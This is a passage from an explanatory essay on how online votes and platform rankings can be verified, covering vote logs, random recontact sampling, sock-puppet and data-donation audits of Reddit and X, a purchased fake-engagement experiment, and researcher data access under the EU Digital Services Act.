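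A log protects votes only after they have entered it. If the site records an upvote as a downvote from the start, the log will preserve the error, just as an audit would confirm a misprinted ballot. Users have to check their own entries to catch this. The public website in Victoria's election gave voters a list where they could check theirs, but that is not evidence that forum users would check their own.

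A log will also preserve fake votes. If an operator casts 300 votes from 300 accounts, every entry will accurately record a vote cast by that account, and anyone who recalculates the total will get the same wrong answer. An election office can compare the number of votes with a register of voters, but a forum has no equivalent register unless it checks that each account belongs to a different person.

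Publishing the votes themselves would at least let outsiders search for suspicious accounts, as StarScout's developers did with GitHub's public records.

Published votes also make independent recounts possible. Teague and Goré describe the 2015 New South Wales election, in which a margin of 3,177 votes, less than 0.1% of the total, decided the last seat in the upper house. The result depended on voters' second and later preferences, which software counted in nearly 400 rounds, partly by random selection. Four months later, the electoral commission still had not released the full preferences, so nobody outside it could check the count. Goré and others had found three bugs in counting software that another Australian electoral commission had published. None had affected an election, but each could have produced a wrong count in some circumstances.

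To recalculate the result, outsiders need the votes, the software and the starting number for its random selection. For a ranked page, they would need the formula, the time of each vote and any adjustments by moderators. Publishing all this would make a secret penalty on a post easy to find, but it would also let cheats work out exactly how many votes they need.

Replacing usernames with random numbers may not protect voters' privacy, because someone who votes in forums about a small town, a rare illness and a particular employer may still be easy to identify. A site could use a new number for each vote, but investigators would then not be able to see which accounts repeatedly vote together.

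Published votes can help a vote buyer even without account numbers. In an election where people rank many candidates, the buyer can tell a seller to put one candidate first and the rest in an unusual order, then look for that order in the published data. Ten minor candidates can be ranked in more than 3.6 million orders, enough to give every seller a different one.

### Asking a random sample of voters

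A site could pick votes at random and ask the people who cast them whether its record is correct, instead of waiting for users to check. The arithmetic is the same as for live tests of voting machines, so about 300 replies would probably be enough to expose an attack on 1% of votes. An attacker would gain nothing by targeting people who seldom check their votes, as long as everyone who is asked replies.

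In practice, many people will not reply. When California's air quality agency tried something similar, only five of 172 people did. At that rate, a site would need to contact more than 10,000 people to get 300 replies. A one-tap question inside an app would probably get more replies, but the people who answered might still differ from those who didn't.

People may also wrongly deny a genuine vote, much as some participants in the Argentine study asked to change answers that nobody had altered. Even if only 1% of people wrongly denied their votes, 300 replies would include about three false denials, roughly the number of true denials expected if an attack had changed 1% of the votes. A few denials should therefore lead staff to examine the records rather than cancel the result.

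Recontacting can expose votes cast in the names of real people, as it did with the emails in California, but not votes from accounts that an operator invented, because the operator will receive the question and confirm the vote. The method can't be used in elections because ballots are secret. The New South Wales review suggests comparing results with opinion polls instead, but a poll could reveal only a large discrepancy, which can also occur in an honest election.

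Random sampling could also help check AI-written summaries, which none of the four measures covers. Suppose a summary says that "a few" participants opposed a plan. Someone could draw 100 comments at random from the thread and classify each one by hand. If 40 opposed the plan, the true share would probably be between 30% and 50%, and the summary would be misleading. This suggestion is untested, and it would measure the share of comments rather than people, so a few prolific commenters or undisclosed agents could distort the result.

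## Testing a ranking system from outside

Most large sites publish neither their votes nor their full ranking rules, so outsiders have to work from the pages those sites display. A reader sees one page at a time, but a change in ranking may show up only when someone compares many pages or follows the same page for months. Researchers can query a site themselves, collect pages from volunteers, look for sudden breaks in a series of figures, or plant items whose correct treatment they already know.

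### Repeating the same query

The simplest test is to load the same page at regular intervals and save every copy. This suits r/popular because everyone should see the same list. Chan and colleagues requested its top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023 through Reddit's API, which lets software request data directly. They recorded 134,661 posts and analysed a random 10,000, comparing each post's rank with its age, score, comments and recent votes.

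Recent votes had the largest effect on whether a post stayed in the top 50. Doubling the votes a post had received in the last ten minutes raised its odds of still being there two minutes later by 161%, and doubling its total comments raised them by 92%. Doubling its age lowered the odds by 39%. Unexpectedly, doubling its score lowered them by 48%, which the researchers think reflects some influence they did not measure.

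The audit's statistical models left most of the ranking unexplained. The model that predicted when a post would move up or down scored only 0.04 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. Sudden moves are normal on r/popular, where a post typically holds its rank for about seven and a half minutes and then jumps to a distant one. If Reddit secretly demoted a single post, the audit would record the fall but could not distinguish it from any other jump.

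The method is better at finding a rule that affects many posts. Posts stayed in the top 100 for 6.1 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 5.1 hours. If Reddit took every post linking to one newspaper out of the top 100 an hour early, an auditor would need about 100 such posts to have a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The auditor would then have to rule out that the newspaper's posts were less popular.

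Even a clear pattern is not enough to establish intent. On Reddit, doubling the share of comments that were toxic or had been removed raised a post's odds of staying in the top ten by 17%. Chan and colleagues write that this does not necessarily mean Reddit designed the ranking to promote hostility, but that they cannot rule that out.

For a personalised feed, researchers use controlled accounts, often called sock puppets:

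1. They create several accounts for each type of user they want to compare, and keep everything the same except one feature, such as which politicians the accounts follow.
2. Software loads the feed from all the accounts at the same times and saves what each one receives.
3. The researchers measure how much the feeds differ between accounts of the same type.
4. They check whether accounts of different types differ by more than that.

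Researchers can easily overlook the need to compare identical accounts with each other. Platforms constantly test new features on some of their users, so even identical accounts may get different pages. Suppose a left-leaning and a right-leaning account share 70 of their top 100 posts. If two identical left-leaning accounts also share only about 70, politics explains none of the difference.

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* used 120 such accounts to collect posts from X's "For You" feed for six weeks during the 2024 US presidential election. Across all the accounts, the feed gave a disproportionate share of exposure to a few very popular users. A system built only to keep people engaged could easily produce this skew. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes another study, which found that X promoted provocative posts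 because they attract engagement.

Because researchers decide how the accounts differ, they can show that following certain politicians caused an account to receive a different feed, but not whether anyone at the company intended the difference. Simulated users also may not represent real users well, and a platform could treat them differently if it detects that they are automated.

### Feeds that volunteers donate

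Data donation records what real people see, so it doesn't need simulated users. Volunteers usually install a browser extension that copies the posts a site shows them and sends the copies to researchers. The researchers then compare feeds across people or over time. Unlike the volunteer auditors in Glasgow, donors don't have to spot anything odd themselves.

Donated feeds need a standard of comparison. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) draws on an earlier study that recruited participants from an online panel and collected two Twitter feeds from each at the same moment, one ranked by Twitter's algorithm and one in chronological order. If a politician supplied 5% of the posts in the chronological feed and 15% in the ranked feed, the algorithm had tripled that politician's share.

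An algorithm that triples someone's share may be responding to how people react to the posts rather than favouring that person. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* therefore also examines which differences between political accounts explain their visibility. If two accounts with similar audiences and engagement receive very different treatment, that is more suspicious, though the cause could be a feature the researchers did not measure.

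A browser extension can record only what the site sends. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* that researchers usually need the platform's help to get the "inventory", the full set of posts that an algorithm considers for a user. A feed that a user donates to researchers can therefore show that a post did not appear, but not whether the algorithm ranked it low, never considered it or deliberately excluded it. A chronological feed partly fills this gap by showing what the accounts a person follows have posted. It does not help with recommended posts from accounts the person does not follow, which make up about half of X's timelines.

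X has published parts of its ranking code, but Piccardi and colleagues point out that the order of posts also depends on machine-learning models that the company keeps private.

Donation works best for changes that affect many people. If a platform hid a post from one user in 1,000, a group of 300 volunteers would have about a 26% chance of including anyone affected. People willing to share their feeds may also differ from other users. An extension for the web version of a site will miss what they see in its phone app. As with controlled accounts, the results can show that users were treated differently, but not who decided on it.

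### A sudden break in July 2024

When researchers cannot see the feed, they can study public counts such as views and likes. If somebody changes a ranking overnight, the affected accounts' counts may jump on that date.

A common way to find the date is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S_t = (x₁ − x̄) + (x₂ − x̄) + … + (x_t − x̄)

Here x is each day's figure and x̄ is the average for the whole period. Suppose an account gets 100 views a day for 50 days and then 200 a day for another 50, for an average of 150. The sum falls by 50 every day to −2,500 on day 50, then climbs back to zero, so the turning point shows when the daily views changed.

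To see whether the break occurred in only one account, researchers compare its growth with that of other accounts over the same dates, a method called difference-in-differences. Graham and Andrejevic (2024), who work at Australian universities, applied both methods to the X account of Elon Musk, the platform's owner. Their data ran from 1 January to 25 October 2024, and the break fell around 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president.

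| Measure | Increase for Musk | Increase for other prominent political accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 52% greater |
| Retweets | 238% | 152% | 34% greater |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 24% greater |

The last column is the ratio of Musk's growth to the other accounts' growth, where growth is the final level divided by the starting level (for views, 2.38 / 1.57). Graham later wrote that Musk's increases "far outstripped" those of other accounts, which is a fair description of the views but somewhat overstates the difference in likes.

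Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, reports the result in absolute numbers. Before the break, Musk's average was about 4.43 million views higher than the other accounts' average, and afterwards it rose by about 6.4 million more than theirs did. Part of that extra rise comes from the size of Musk's audience. If every account had grown by 57%, Musk's lead would have widened by 57% of 4.43 million, or about 2.5 million views. General growth does not account for the remaining 3.9 million or so.

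In a second analysis, the researchers compared five popular Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones, using 56,184 posts. After the break on 14 July, the Republican-leaning accounts gained about 952,000 extra views, but retweets did not differ significantly between the parties. This pattern is compatible with a change in ranking, because if X had boosted one side's visibility, its views could rise without a matching rise in retweets. It is also compatible with curious readers looking at posts they didn't want to share.

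The most serious difficulty is the date, because a gunman tried to assassinate Trump on 13 July and Musk endorsed him shortly afterwards. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* criticises the analysis for not mentioning the attack and for relying on so few accounts. Comparing Musk with other political accounts removes any effect the news had on all of them equally, but not the extra interest Musk attracted by endorsing a candidate that day.

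A routine update to X's ranking could also have favoured accounts like Musk's without anyone singling them out. Adding non-political accounts to the comparison would help. If popular cooking accounts had jumped on the same day, a general change to the platform, or to how it counts views, would be more likely than a burst of political interest.

Musk's record makes a deliberate boost plausible. In 2023, he reportedly had about 80 engineers increase the reach of his own posts after a post by President Biden did better. But that does not show what happened in July 2024. Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that nobody can be sure without access to X's systems, and X did not answer a request for comment. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who read the paper, told Iyer that it was hard to tell an intentional change from "a quirk of a warped algorithm". The analysis is good evidence that something changed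 in mid-July, but only weak evidence that anyone at X was responsible.

### Buying fake engagement

Researchers can test a platform by planting fake engagement on it. They publish posts, buy fake likes and comments for them from commercial sellers, and check some weeks later how many are left. Because they bought the engagement, they know it is fake and should be removed, whereas developers of detectors for coordinated accounts usually have to infer what is fake.

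The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has run tests of this kind since 2019. In the latest test, reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) set up 28 fake accounts on seven platforms between September and November 2025 and published 126 posts on non-political subjects. They then bought engagement from ten sellers for a few hundred euros. The engagement included 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and they traced it to 30,011 accounts.

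| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement remaining after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the published report gives both) |

On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. This is a plain average of the seven percentages, and half of it comes from X and the Russian network VKontakte.

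Removing an account did not always remove its votes. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of their engagement, and Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts with no fall in engagement. The researchers checked engagement a week before they checked accounts, which may explain some of the gap, but they confirm that engagement from deleted accounts stayed active on VKontakte. A site can therefore report banning thousands of fake voters while its public counts are still wrong.

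Removal was also slow compared with how quickly posts leave a ranked page. The sellers delivered about 76% of the order within 72 hours, while an average post on r/popular drops out of the top 100 after about six hours. Deleting a fake vote a month later corrects the vote count but doesn't bring back the readers that other posts lost.

The researchers treat slow delivery as a sign of good defences. Delivery was slower than in 2024, when sellers completed 96% of orders in that time. But sellers may also spread out an order to make it look natural, and some of the engagement may have disappeared because sellers withdrew or reused their accounts.

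Five weeks after the purchase, the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms. No platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days, and X removed 2.5%. Accounts that have survived five weeks are probably harder to recognise than the rest, so these figures may understate how well user reports work. TikTok removed the fake activity on posts the researchers showed it, but left similar activity on posts they had not shown it.

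The experiment did not measure a false alarm rate, so VKontakte may have reached 96% by also shutting out many real people. To find out, researchers would have to plant genuine accounts and see how many the platforms removed.

Planted items can test how a platform handles manipulation by others, but not whether it manipulates its own ranking. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recorded what the platforms removed, but not whether the purchases moved any posts higher. To test for favouritism, a researcher could publish pairs of posts that differ only in, say, the party they praise, and compare how many people see each. The researcher would need dozens of pairs, because chance affects the first few votes and early votes affect what follows.

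This method comes closest to establishing a cause, because the researchers placed the order themselves. Even so, Latvia's financial intelligence unit could trace only four of the ten cryptocurrency payments to a seller. The other six passed through payment services that pool their customers' money. An investigator who starts from a suspicious post and does not know who paid for it has even less information.

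### Getting data from the platforms

Outside tests leave the cause uncertain mainly because the company holds the records that could identify it, such as its internal log of ranking changes. Many platforms have also become harder to study from outside. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that X withdrew its free API for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in 2024. Graham and Andrejevic could not be certain that they had collected every post, partly because of X's restrictions.

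Reddit has restricted its API too. Chan and colleagues took their comment data from Pushshift, an outside archive of Reddit that has since shut down, so anyone repeating the r/popular audit would need another source. In Britain, a taskforce on access to social media data concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

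The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. The right covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. For data that only the company holds, a national regulator must first approve them as "vetted researchers".

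Platforms have interpreted the first route very differently. According to Snurblog, a tracker based on researchers' own accounts shows that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. The two platforms' applicants may have differed, and researchers with a complaint may be more likely to report their results. But the European Commission has also found fault with X, which it fined €120 million under the DSA (Digital Watch, *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*). Under the decision, platforms may not use access fees to restrict this research, or reject applicants only because they aren't affiliated with an institution, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*.

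The second route is the one that could explain a sudden change in ranking. A researcher applies to a regulator, which checks the application against a list of conditions. If the regulator approves it, the platform receives a formal request for the data. The platform can ask for amendments, and the two sides may go to mediation before the researcher gets any data, according to Mondaq.

DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is a team's account of applying for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026 that the application had failed five of seven criteria, partly because the team had not proved its members' research status or fully explained their independence from commercial interests. Two members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the failure.

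By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications for access to platforms' internal data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports, from a talk by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS, that they had still not approved any as of 16 September. Almost a year after the portal opened, no outside researcher had yet obtained a platform's internal data under the law.

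Some of the delay is understandable, because the data may include private information about millions of people. But the conditions limit which questions researchers can ask. They must apply separately for each platform, and their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, including risks to elections. A study of X's effect on an American election might not qualify. Applicants must also describe data they have never seen, and Weller called the catalogues that platforms publish to help them "highly superficial".

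The Commission has also designated Reddit a very large platform, and Reddit has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the same rules, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers could then apply for records of how r/popular ranks posts, including the influences that Chan and colleagues could not measure.

A company that secretly changed a ranking would also supply the records used to check it. Weller recommends combining official data with feeds donated by volunteers and pages that researchers collect themselves. If the company's records showed a post in third place but 200 volunteers saw it in thirtieth, the company would have to explain the difference.
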